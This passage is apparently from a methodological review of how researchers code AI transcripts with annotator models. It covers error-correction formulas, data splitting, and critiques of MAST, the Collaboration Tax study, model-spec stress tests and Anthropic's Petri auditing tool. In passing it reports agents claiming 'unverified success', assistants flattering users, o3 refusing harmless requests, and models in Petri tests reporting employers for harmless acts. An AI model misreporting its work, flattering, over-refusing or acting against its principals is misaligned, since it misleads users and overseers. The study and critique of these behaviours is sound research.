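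Ordinary preregistration may not be enough, because a researcher can run the whole analysis privately in an afternoon and then register the version that worked. Thomas and colleagues therefore propose registering the analysis for the next language model before anyone can use that model.

These error rates probably overstate the risk for someone using a current annotator. The 18 models are well behind today's best, and larger models in the study made fewer errors, although the improvement slowed with size. Baumann and colleagues also count two analyses as contradictory if one falls just below the threshold for significance and the other just above it, even when their estimates are nearly the same. Errors were most common near that threshold. But the results were largely unchanged when they checked the effect of this way of counting, and it doesn't explain the reversed differences. They also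 removed texts on which the human coders disagreed, so their labeling tasks may have been easier than coding ordinary transcripts.

### Finding categories on one sample and counting on another

Baumann and colleagues started with fixed categories. When researchers also discover the categories in their data, they can mistake noise for a finding even if every label is correct.

Suppose a company tests two system prompts that lead to identical behavior. A pipeline finds 200 categories in the transcripts, and the researchers compare how often each occurs under the two prompts. At the usual 5% significance level, about ten categories will differ significantly by chance. If the researchers report those ten with the same transcripts as evidence, all ten will look like real effects. If they retested the ten on new transcripts, an average of only about 0.5 would differ significantly again.

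Egami, Fong and colleagues (2022), in *How to make causal inferences using texts*, identify a more basic problem. In an experiment, the categories that researchers find can depend on which people happened to get the treatment. They imagine four people who write about politics:

| | Topic with the treatment | Topic without it |
|---|---|---|
| Persons 1 and 2 | Candidates' morals | Taxes |
| Persons 3 and 4 | Polarization | Immigration |

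If persons 1 and 2 get the treatment, the researchers see only texts about morals and immigration and create two categories. If persons 1 and 3 get it, the researchers see all four topics and create four categories. There are six ways to treat two of the four people. Two of these lead to two categories, and the other four lead to four categories.

Researchers normally judge a method by asking how its estimates would vary if they assigned the treatment again. That question has no clear answer here, because a new assignment could remove the category whose frequency they were estimating. For example, an effect on "taxes" is undefined in an experiment that produced no tax category.

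Researchers can address this by setting some of the data aside, as they can when they keep revising a prompt. They use one randomly chosen part to find the categories and write the codebook, then freeze the codebook and estimate effects on the other part. The categories then no longer depend on how treatments were assigned in the second part.

Transcripts are best split by user or task, since ten conversations with one user may contain the same odd behavior, and putting five in each part would make it look like a general pattern. The main drawback of splitting is that each part has fewer cases. If a behavior occurs 20 times in the dataset, about ten cases will be left for discovering it and ten for counting it. Splitting also doesn't correct the annotator's biases, because the same model codes both parts.

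Egami and colleagues also warn against comparing scores across collections that need different coding rules. A codebook for right-wing populism would need different criteria for American and British editorials, so a score of 0.9 doesn't mean the same in both countries. They suggest comparing the direction of an effect across the two countries instead of its size. Similarly, "unverified success" needs one set of rules for a coding agent and another for an assistant that does research. A team could test whether a new system prompt reduces the rate in both, but shouldn't conclude much from a rate of 9% in one and 6% in the other.

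### Correcting a count for known error rates

If researchers know how often the annotator makes mistakes, they can correct a count. They need two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the annotator flags, and specificity is the share of other transcripts that it correctly leaves unflagged. The observed rate is made up of real cases that the annotator caught and false alarms:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

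Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose an annotator flags unverified success in 12% of the runs of two coding agents. Its sensitivity is 0.80 for both. Its specificity is 0.95 for agent A and only 0.90 for agent B, perhaps because B ends every run with a cheerful summary. The true rates are then:

- **Agent A:** (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.75, or 9.3%
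- **Agent B:** (0.12 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.02 / 0.70, or 2.9%

Agent A has more than three times as many real cases, although the observed rates are identical. We can see why by counting the flags in 1,000 runs of each:

| | Real cases | Real cases flagged | False alarms | Total flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 93 | 75 | 45 | 120 |
| Agent B | 29 | 23 | 97 | 120 |

To estimate the error rates, people have to code a sample of runs from each agent. Using one agent's error rates for both would hide the difference that the correction is supposed to reveal. The sample must include runs that the annotator didn't flag, or the researchers won't find the cases it missed.

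Small errors in specificity greatly change the corrected rate. If the specificity for agent B is actually 0.88, its true rate is zero. If the researchers estimate specificity from 200 runs of each agent that people have judged to be free of the behavior, the margin of error allows a true rate of about 6% to 13% for agent A and 0% to 8% for agent B. These ranges overlap, so the researchers can't be sure that A is worse. With 2,000 such runs per agent, the ranges narrow to about 8% to 11% and 1% to 5%, and the difference is clear. Uncertainty about sensitivity would widen all of these ranges somewhat.

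The formula also gives a negative estimate when the observed rate is lower than the expected rate of false alarms. Usually this means the behavior is rare or the estimated specificity is too low. If sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the annotator flags real cases no more often than other transcripts, and no formula can recover the true rate.

### Correcting results with a hand-coded sample

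Two newer methods use human codes without separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. In prediction-powered inference, researchers start with the annotator's result for the whole dataset and subtract its average error, which they estimate from a random, hand-coded sample. For example, an annotator flags 12% of 10,000 runs. In a sample of 500, it flags 62 runs (12.4%), while people flag 32 (6.4%). The annotator's rate is 6 percentage points too high in the sample, so the corrected estimate for the whole dataset is 12% − 6%, or 6%.

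Design-based supervised learning applies a similar correction to each transcript, so that researchers can use the results in a regression. The annotator's code is 1 if the behavior is present and 0 if it is absent. For a transcript that people have also coded, the researchers replace the annotator's code with:

annotator's code + (human code − annotator's code) / probability of being in the sample

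If people code 5% of the transcripts by hand, the corrected value for a false alarm is 1 + (0 − 1) / 0.05, or −19. That value is meaningless for a single transcript, but the average is still correct because each hand-coded transcript represents 20 in the full dataset. The method works even if the annotator is badly biased. Researchers must know each transcript's chance of being sampled, and that chance can't be zero, but they can sample flagged transcripts more heavily.

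*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) provides worked examples with software for both methods. It also explains why researchers should find out what kind of errors an annotator makes. Random errors mainly weaken the relationships in the data, which can hide a real difference, while systematic errors can bias an estimate in one direction.

These corrections reduce false findings but can make real differences harder to detect. Baumann and colleagues tested design-based supervised learning and a related method that has people code the texts the annotator is most likely to get wrong. Both greatly reduced the rate of false differences, and the second brought it down to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels. But the corrected analyses missed real differences much more often than uncorrected ones, by up to 60 percentage points.

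Using only human labels often worked better. With 100 human labels, researchers would have reported false differences about 10% of the time, compared with 30% to 40% when they combined human and machine labels without a correction. With 1,000 human labels, the overall risk of a wrong conclusion was about 20%, lower on average than for any method that used a language model.

That advice suits common behaviors better than rare ones. Most values in the study of Claude are so rare that a given one would probably not appear in a random sample of 1,000 conversations. Researchers would need to use the annotator to find likely cases, then have people code many of those and a smaller random sample of the rest. In that study, however, people could read only the conversations that users had submitted as feedback. Nobody knows how likely any given conversation was to be submitted, so these corrections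 wouldn't have been reliable.

All of these methods assume the human codes are correct, so they correct the count without validating the category. Suppose the codebook defines "unverified success" as any run that ends with the word "done" and has no test command after the last edit. That would include a run in which the agent fixed a typo in a comment and had nothing to test. With enough human coding, researchers could precisely estimate the frequency of runs that fit this definition and still not know how often the agent misled anyone about its work.

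## How recent studies of model behavior stand up to these tests

People can often repair a loose definition by reading more transcripts, and one widely reused failure taxonomy began with close reading. For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) had people code 150 traces of agent teams at work. This produced MAST, a list of 14 failure modes that other researchers have since compared with their own lists. The codes can't have come from an annotator model's vocabulary, because people wrote them.

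### MAST and the model that applies it

The coders worked through 15 traces in three rounds, discussing their disagreements after each round, and reached a kappa of 0.88, which is very high for this kind of material. This is a good way to write clear definitions, but the score measures agreement among coders who had learned to use the list together. Newcomers with only the written definitions might agree less.

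Fifteen traces are also too few to test rare modes. A mode that occurs in 5% of traces has a 46% chance of appearing in none of the 15, so the overall kappa is almost no evidence of whether coders can recognize it.

A model then applied the list to a much larger collection of more than 1,600 traces from seven agent frameworks, according to the conference abstract. The model's agreement with people was 0.77 when its prompt included worked examples and 0.58 when it didn't. Human reading therefore supports the claim that teams fail in these ways, but the estimates of how often they fail in each way depend on one model and one prompt. A small false-alarm rate could still double the count for a rare mode while barely changing an average over 14 modes.

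The easiest useful check is to measure the annotator's error rate for each mode. People have already coded 150 traces, so the researchers could run the annotator on those and see where it goes wrong. The rarest modes would need more hand-coded traces.

Other researchers now use MAST as a ready-made instrument. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026), for example, uses its 14 modes to describe errors in agent teams that adapt their own structure. Reusing the modes saves a lot of work and makes studies easier to compare, provided that everyone applies them in the same way.

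*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studied agents making forecasts together and found a case in which they drifted toward a midpoint between their estimates. It reports that the case fits no single MAST mode and names 2.4 as the closest, describing that mode as agents settling on different interpretations of one target. In MAST, however, mode 2.4 is withholding information, so pooling counts of "2.4" from the two papers would combine different behaviors.

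New settings also produce failures that MAST's 14 modes don't cover. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* lists five failure modes in how agents find and delegate to one another, and two have no counterpart in MAST. In one, whether an agent gets found depends on how the search was worded. In the other, nobody discovers that an agent has the needed ability. An annotator limited to MAST's modes would have to put such cases in the wrong mode or leave them out.

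*MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for agent teams, had three additional models assign causes to the same failures. They disagreed about the finer causes, even though they used the same definitions and inputs. These models saw only the team's final response and the correct answer. Someone watching a run that never stops would easily see that it had failed, but this may not be clear from the last message alone.

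### Sixteen clusters and four stages

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, gave each of two agents half of a puzzle and compared their score with a single agent's score on the whole puzzle. They call the shortfall the collaboration tax. Using 32 kinds of puzzle and 11 models, they argue that it comes from four steps in the conversation. Agents state things that neither half supports, fail to ask their partner for missing facts, don't combine the two halves, and accept an answer without reworking it.

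To find these steps, the researchers had GPT-4o mini describe what went wrong in 700 failed conversations. The prompt sensibly listed no types of failure. They turned the descriptions into counts of distinctive words and grouped them with k-means into 16 clusters. A model named the clusters and was not allowed to use vague words such as "verification" and "communicate". The researchers then sorted the clusters into four stages, following an existing theory of how people establish common ground in conversation.

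Banning certain words kept the model from giving every cluster the same name, but it couldn't change what was in the clusters. Each of the 16 clusters has a different puzzle as its largest source. Grouping by words would be likely to produce this result, since descriptions of maze failures mention walls and descriptions of scheduling failures mention meetings. Sun and colleagues also selected for separation by subject when they chose k, the number of clusters, because they took the smallest value at which each cluster had a single dominant family of puzzles.

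The sorting into stages was also a matter of judgment, as these four clusters show:

| Cluster name | Largest source | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Stated incorrect counts without confirmation | Graph attributes | Unsupported claims |
| Failed to confirm wall layout | Maze | Not asking |
| Moved without confirming layout | Cube | Not combining |
| Stated status without confirmation | Flood fill | Not combining |

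The cluster "moved without confirming layout" could easily be grouped with "failed to confirm wall layout". It is the largest cluster, with 109 descriptions. Moving it would reduce the "not combining" stage from 33% of the descriptions to 18% and raise "not asking" from 12% to 27%. Three people who haven't seen the original assignments could re-sort all 16 clusters in an afternoon.

Fortunately, the main results don't depend on those shares. A separate judge model answered a yes-or-no question about each stage for every conversation, without seeing the clusters. Four experts answered the same questions for 100 conversations, blind to the judge's answers and to the score:

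| Question | Agreement among experts (Fleiss' kappa) | Judge and expert majority (Cohen's kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Were all claims supported? | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Did an agent ask for a specific fact? | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Did they combine the two halves? | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Did the receiver rework the answer? | 0.57 | 0.51 |

The experts agreed least about unsupported claims, yet the judge matched their majority well. Sun and colleagues plausibly suggest that voting evens out differences in how strict each expert is. If so, the rate of unsupported claims depends on where one sets the threshold. Long transcripts also contain more claims to check, so differences between puzzles may partly reflect how much the agents wrote. Comparing conversations of similar length would reduce this effect.

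The study goes further than most by trying to repair the failures it names. Adding four instructions to the agents' prompt, one for each stage, closed 38% of the gap between pairs and single agents. The researchers then removed the instructions one at a time:

| Instructions given | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| All four | 38% |
| Without "support your claims" | 28% |
| Without "ask your partner" | 18% |
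| Without "combine the halves" | 36% |
| Without "rework the answer" | 10% |

In the recorded conversations, combining the halves was the best single predictor of the gap, and reworking the answer added almost no predictive power beyond that. In the experiment, removing the instruction to combine the halves made hardly any difference, while removing the instruction to rework the answer eliminated most of the benefit. The margins of error are wide (roughly 13 to 15 points for each figure), and the other three instructions may lead agents to combine what they know even without that instruction. Still, researchers who had only the correlations would probably have picked the wrong stage to fix first.

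Every condition with added instructions told the agents to be more careful in some way. A control prompt of the same length that only asked them to think hard and cooperate would show how much of the 38% depends on the four stages, and it would require no new human coding.

### A category that failed debates can hardly avoid

Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied groups of agents that answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds. They report failures of recovery or correction in 94.9% of failed debates and failures of consensus or decision in 83.4%. From this they conclude that the main problem is how groups handle mistakes, not the mistakes agents make in the first round.

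The researchers fixed six broad categories in advance. GPT-5.4-nano summarized each debate and wrote short tags, then sorted the tags into the six categories or left them unassigned. It then proposed narrower labels from samples of 50 tags, and people removed redundant labels. New labels could also come from clusters of unassigned tags, and any label with more than 600 tags was split. The transcripts could therefore change the lower levels of the taxonomy, but not the six top categories.

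The headline percentages are also hard to interpret because the study kept only the 3,211 of 3,543 failed runs that lasted more than one round. That is reasonable for research on interaction, but it removed the failures in which the group immediately settled on a wrong answer, which are the clearest examples of first-round mistakes.

The definition of a recovery failure affects the result even more. It applies when an error or disagreement appears and the group fails to detect it, repair it or keep the better-supported answer. Most of the debates continued past the first round only because the agents hadn't agreed, and every debate in the sample ended with a wrong answer. Nearly all of them would therefore meet the definition whatever the agents said to each other, so the sample and the definition guarantee a figure close to 94.9%.

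To find out which errors actually distinguish failures, Pitre and colleagues also coded 500 debates that ended correctly:

| Error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Any recovery failure | 37% | 94% |
| Premature consensus | 20% | 71% |
| Persistent wrong framing | 8% | 60% |
| Any communication failure | 35% | 18% |

This comparison is valuable, but its two columns came from different prompts. The instructions for failed debates presupposed that they had failed, whereas the annotator listed errors in successful debates without being told the outcome. In the last row, communication failures seem almost twice as common in successful debates, which the researchers attribute to the second prompt picking up minor issues that the first had missed. They sensibly advise readers to trust only the large gaps.

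The prompts may account for much of even the large gaps. In another part of the study, a newer model coded 304 debates without access to their outcomes. The debates came in pairs on the same question, one correct and one incorrect. The model found premature consensus in 134 debates, split almost evenly between correct and incorrect ones, so the earlier gap between 20% and 71% had almost disappeared.

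The two analyses also differ in other ways, any of which could have shrunk the gap. The second used stricter conditions for premature consensus, included programming tasks, and paired the debates by question, which removed differences in difficulty. But knowledge of the outcome is still an obvious possible explanation, because quick agreement looks premature only when the answer turns out to be wrong. Running the blind prompt on 500 of the failed debates would show how much of the gap remains, and would cost about $2 or $3 based on the paper's figures.

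The check against human coders is better designed. Three people described what had gone wrong in each of 200 failed debates before they saw the taxonomy, a kind of blind coding that *Values in the Wild* lacked. The researchers could match 93.4% of the errors people described to a narrow label and 98.1% to a broad category. However, this mainly tests whether the taxonomy leaves anything out, and almost any complaint about a debate would fit one of six categories as broad as "reasoning" and "communication".

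When people then used the taxonomy, the automatic labels matched their final decisions with an F1 score of 0.91 for broad categories and 0.84 for narrow ones. F1 doesn't correct for chance agreement, which is high here because some categories are so common. If the human labels were about as frequent as the automatic ones, a program that assigned the same five broad categories to every debate would score about 0.77. The automatic labels still did clearly better than that, but by a smaller margin than 0.91 suggests.

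The study also had several models assign the labels directly from whole debates, without the intermediate summaries and tags. Their results varied widely and were especially poor for the narrow labels. The same problem could affect studies that apply MAST or a similar list by giving a model the trace and the definitions. A model that distinguishes consensus problems from reasoning problems may still fail to distinguish a correction that agents ignored from one they adopted and then reversed.

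Another of the paper's tests is weaker evidence than it seems that the labels are reproducible. Fifty randomly chosen debates were enough to recover all the top-level categories, and 500 recovered 95% of the narrow labels. But the debates had already been labeled, so the test measures how large a sample must be to contain examples of the existing labels. Testing whether the same labels would emerge again would require several complete runs of the pipeline, each on different debates.

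### When a taxonomy becomes a test

MAST's users apply its codes to new traces. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, used the 3,307 values from *Values in the Wild* more ambitiously, to write the test itself. They wanted to find places where the rules in a model spec, a developer's document about how its models should behave, conflict or leave too much open.

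The researchers drew 150,000 random pairs of values and had Claude 4 Opus, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3 write requests in which an assistant can't fully honor both. One request asks for a paragraph promising a company's board that moving to the cloud will cut costs by half, with no caveats. In further versions, the user leans toward one value or the other. This produced more than 410,000 scenarios, which twelve models answered. To score the answers, the researchers used a seven-point scale that Claude 4 Opus wrote for each scenario, from strongly opposing a value to strongly favoring it.

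The paper calls the list of values comprehensive. It is certainly long, but anything that shaped the list now shapes the test:

| In the original list | In the new test |
|---|---|
| A filter removed conversations rated as objective | Values that matter mainly in routine work get few scenarios |
| Privacy rules removed labels from only a few conversations | Those values get none |
| Near-synonyms count as separate values | The ideas behind them get extra scenarios |
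| All the values came from conversations with Claude | A value that only other assistants express gets none |
| The second level has 26 groups | Every value found in the 12 models must go into one of them |

For the third row, each label appears in about 91 of the 150,000 pairs on average, however common or rare it was in the original conversations. "Technical excellence", "technical competence" and "technical precision" together appear in about 272. A value that the annotator always called by one name appears in a third as many, only because its wording was more consistent.

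Mislabeled behavior is harder to notice. If an annotator had recorded flattery as "emotional validation", flattery would appear in the new test as a legitimate value to balance against honesty, and an assistant that flattered the user would score as favoring a good value.

Zhang and colleagues report that safety measures blocked many attempts to generate dangerous requests for the scenarios, so the data include too few serious biological and chemical risks. A low rate of problems in those areas would be weak evidence that the rules are clear.

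These gaps barely affect some of the findings. The researchers identified contradictions in OpenAI's published spec by reading particular scenarios, such as the tension between assuming that users mean well and refusing help that could be dangerous. A real contradiction exists regardless of what led someone to look for it, so for this purpose the list of values only has to be a source of interesting requests.

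The evidence that disagreement between models reveals bad rules is also fairly independent of the taxonomy, because judges checked the models' answers against the spec itself and didn't need the value labels. OpenAI's five models all broke the spec or were borderline in 0.7% of the scenarios where their answers were similar, and in 9.7% of those where their answers differed most.

The second figure, 9.7%, depends heavily on the judges. In one sample, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of the answers, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each flagged about 36%. Agreement among the three (kappa) was 0.42. The 9.7% comes from a majority vote, and it rises to 49.4% if a flag from any one judge is enough.

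The researchers read the disagreements and concluded that most came from different interpretations of the spec. In one case, the model judges disagreed over whether a science curriculum without evolution was inaccurate or just incomplete, which is a good example of an unclear rule. But judges can also disagree because they have different habits. To separate the two causes, a few people could judge 100 answers on which the models disagreed and 100 on which they agreed, without knowing which were which. If the people disagree mostly about the first group, the spec is probably ambiguous there.

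The evidence for differences between developers is weaker. Claude 4 Opus listed the values that each answer expressed distinctively compared with the others, to show which values each model favors. This instruction excludes any value that all 12 models express, however prominent it is in their answers. An algorithm then matched each value to the nearest of the 26 groups, with no option for values that fit none. The result that Claude models more often show "ethical responsibility" and OpenAI's more often show "efficiency and resource optimization" may be right, but Claude produced the original list, described the new answers and wrote the scoring scales.

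The search for unusual answers can similarly miss traits shared by a whole family of models. A model counts as an outlier when its score differs by at least four points from those of at least nine of the 11 other models. Five of the 12 are Claude models and five are OpenAI's. If all five Claude models take the same extreme position, each differs from at most seven others, so none of them counts. At most three models can share a position and still count as outliers. Grok 4, the only model from its developer, was one of the two most frequent outliers, and the rule made it easier for Grok 4 to qualify than for models that share a trait with their whole family.

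Researchers could address the duplicated values without running any model again by reweighting the existing scenarios so that each of the 26 groups counts equally, then checking whether the differences between developers remain. To look for missing values, they could write 1,000 scenarios from another list, such as one drawn from the spec's own principles.

### Defining the harm before counting it

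Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, avoided some of these problems by first deciding what to look for. They studied whether conversations with Claude could weaken people's control over their own beliefs and choices, and defined three ways this might happen: a user comes to believe something false, makes a value judgment that isn't really their own, or acts against their own values. They coded 1.5 million conversations for these risks, and only then grouped the worrying ones to see what they had in common.

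Because the researchers flag conversations before clustering them, the main counts stay the same whether they divide the flagged conversations into 10 patterns or 50. The patterns describe what happens in those conversations, such as assistants confirming users' beliefs that others are persecuting them, or writing entire personal messages that users seem to have sent unchanged.

The study reports severe risk in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. For something this rare, false alarms could make up much of the count. If the true rate were one in 2,000, a false-alarm rate of 0.05% would make the reported rate about twice the true one.

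Sharma and colleagues code transcripts for risk of harm, but a transcript seldom shows what the user went on to believe or do. Users gave higher ratings to conversations coded as riskier, and this one piece of evidence from outside the coding makes it less likely that the codes are just noise. Users may enjoy being agreed with, but a warm tone could also raise both the ratings and the risk codes.

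Researchers could easily test whether the category partly measures tone by using invented conversations, which raise no privacy problems. They could write the same advice in a warm version and a flat one, with the assistant endorsing exactly the same beliefs and choices in both. If the annotator rates the warm version as much riskier, the category is partly measuring tone.

### Audits with a fixed list

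Anthropic's Petri, an open-source tool released in 2025, does not use clustering. A researcher writes a short instruction, for example to test whether a model will deceive its employer. An auditor model then plays the user, invents the tools and documents that the model being tested needs, and continues the conversation for many turns. A judge model scores the transcript on dimensions chosen in advance, such as deception, sycophancy and power-seeking.

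Every target gets scores on the same dimensions, so a comparison between models doesn't depend on where an algorithm draws category boundaries. Researchers can also repeat an audit or change one detail of a scenario, which they can't do with recorded conversations from real users.

Anthropic's first tests with Petri show how useful it is to include harmless scenarios. Some models tried to report their employers for wrongdoing, sometimes even when the scenario made clear that the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as putting sugar in candy. Without the harmless scenarios, readers could have taken the reports as a sign of moral judgment. The results make it seem more likely that the models were partly following a familiar story about a corrupt company.

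The fixed list of dimensions is also the main weakness. If no dimension covers reporting success without checking the work, a judge may give a transcript where a model does this low scores on every dimension, and the audit will look reassuring. The auditor may also keep inventing the same kind of company or applying the same kind of pressure, so the scores describe how a model behaves with that auditor. Running the same instructions with an auditor from another developer would show how much the scores depend on the auditor.

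To look for missing dimensions, researchers could take 200 transcripts that score low on every existing dimension and have an annotator from another developer code them without preset categories. People would then read the transcripts in any category that the existing dimensions don't cover.

A finding is also more credible when different kinds of audit agree on it. Zhang and colleagues found that o3 refused sensitive requests outright more often than other models did. They note that this matches a 2025 exercise in which Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models and found that o3 blocked the worst requests but also refused more harmless ones. The two studies used different scenarios, so the finding is less likely to be an artifact of the list of values.

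### The studies compared

| Study | Source of the categories | Main check | What else could explain the results | Cheapest useful test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cemri and colleagues (MAST) | People reading 150 traces | Kappa of 0.88 among people and 0.77 between model and people | Annotator errors on rare modes | Error rates for each mode on hand-coded traces |
| Sun and colleagues | Clusters of model-written descriptions, sorted by an existing theory | Blind coding by four experts, and prompts aimed at each stage | Clusters follow the puzzles, and any careful prompt might help | A control prompt of the same length |
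| Pitre and colleagues | Six categories set in advance, with model-written labels below | Open coding by people who hadn't seen the list | The annotator knew which debates had failed | The blind prompt on 500 failed debates |
| Zhang and colleagues | The values from *Values in the Wild* | Three judges, with a kappa of 0.42 | Gaps and duplicates in the list, and Claude's part in the scoring | Reweighting the existing scenarios |
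| Sharma and colleagues | Three harms defined in advance | Comparison with users' ratings | False alarms, or a response to warm tone | The same advice in warm and flat versions |
| Petri | Dimensions chosen by researchers | Harmless versions of the scenarios | The auditor's habits, and behaviors nobody listed | Open coding of low-scoring transcripts |

Most of these tests use transcripts and labels that the researchers already have. Outsiders can run them too, but only if a study publishes enough material:

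- The full text of every prompt, including earlier versions and the reasons for changing them. If different groups of transcripts got different prompts, the paper should say so next to the comparison.
- The exact version and settings of each model, and which steps it carried out. A reader should be able to see when one developer's models wrote the categories, assigned them and produced the behavior.
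- All the runs, including discarded ones, with the codes for each transcript. Where privacy rules this out, researchers can publish the results for synthetic or donated conversations.
- The number of categories and levels, who or what chose them, and any thresholds for splitting or merging. The counts should be consistent throughout, whereas Pitre and colleagues give 24 labels for one level in the main text and 26 in an appendix.
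- Human codes written before the coders saw the model's labels, with agreement for each category and the number of cases behind it.
- The main results under at least one other reasonable taxonomy, such as a coarser version, one from another developer's model or one written by people. If two assistants change places when the categories change, the paper should report both rankings.
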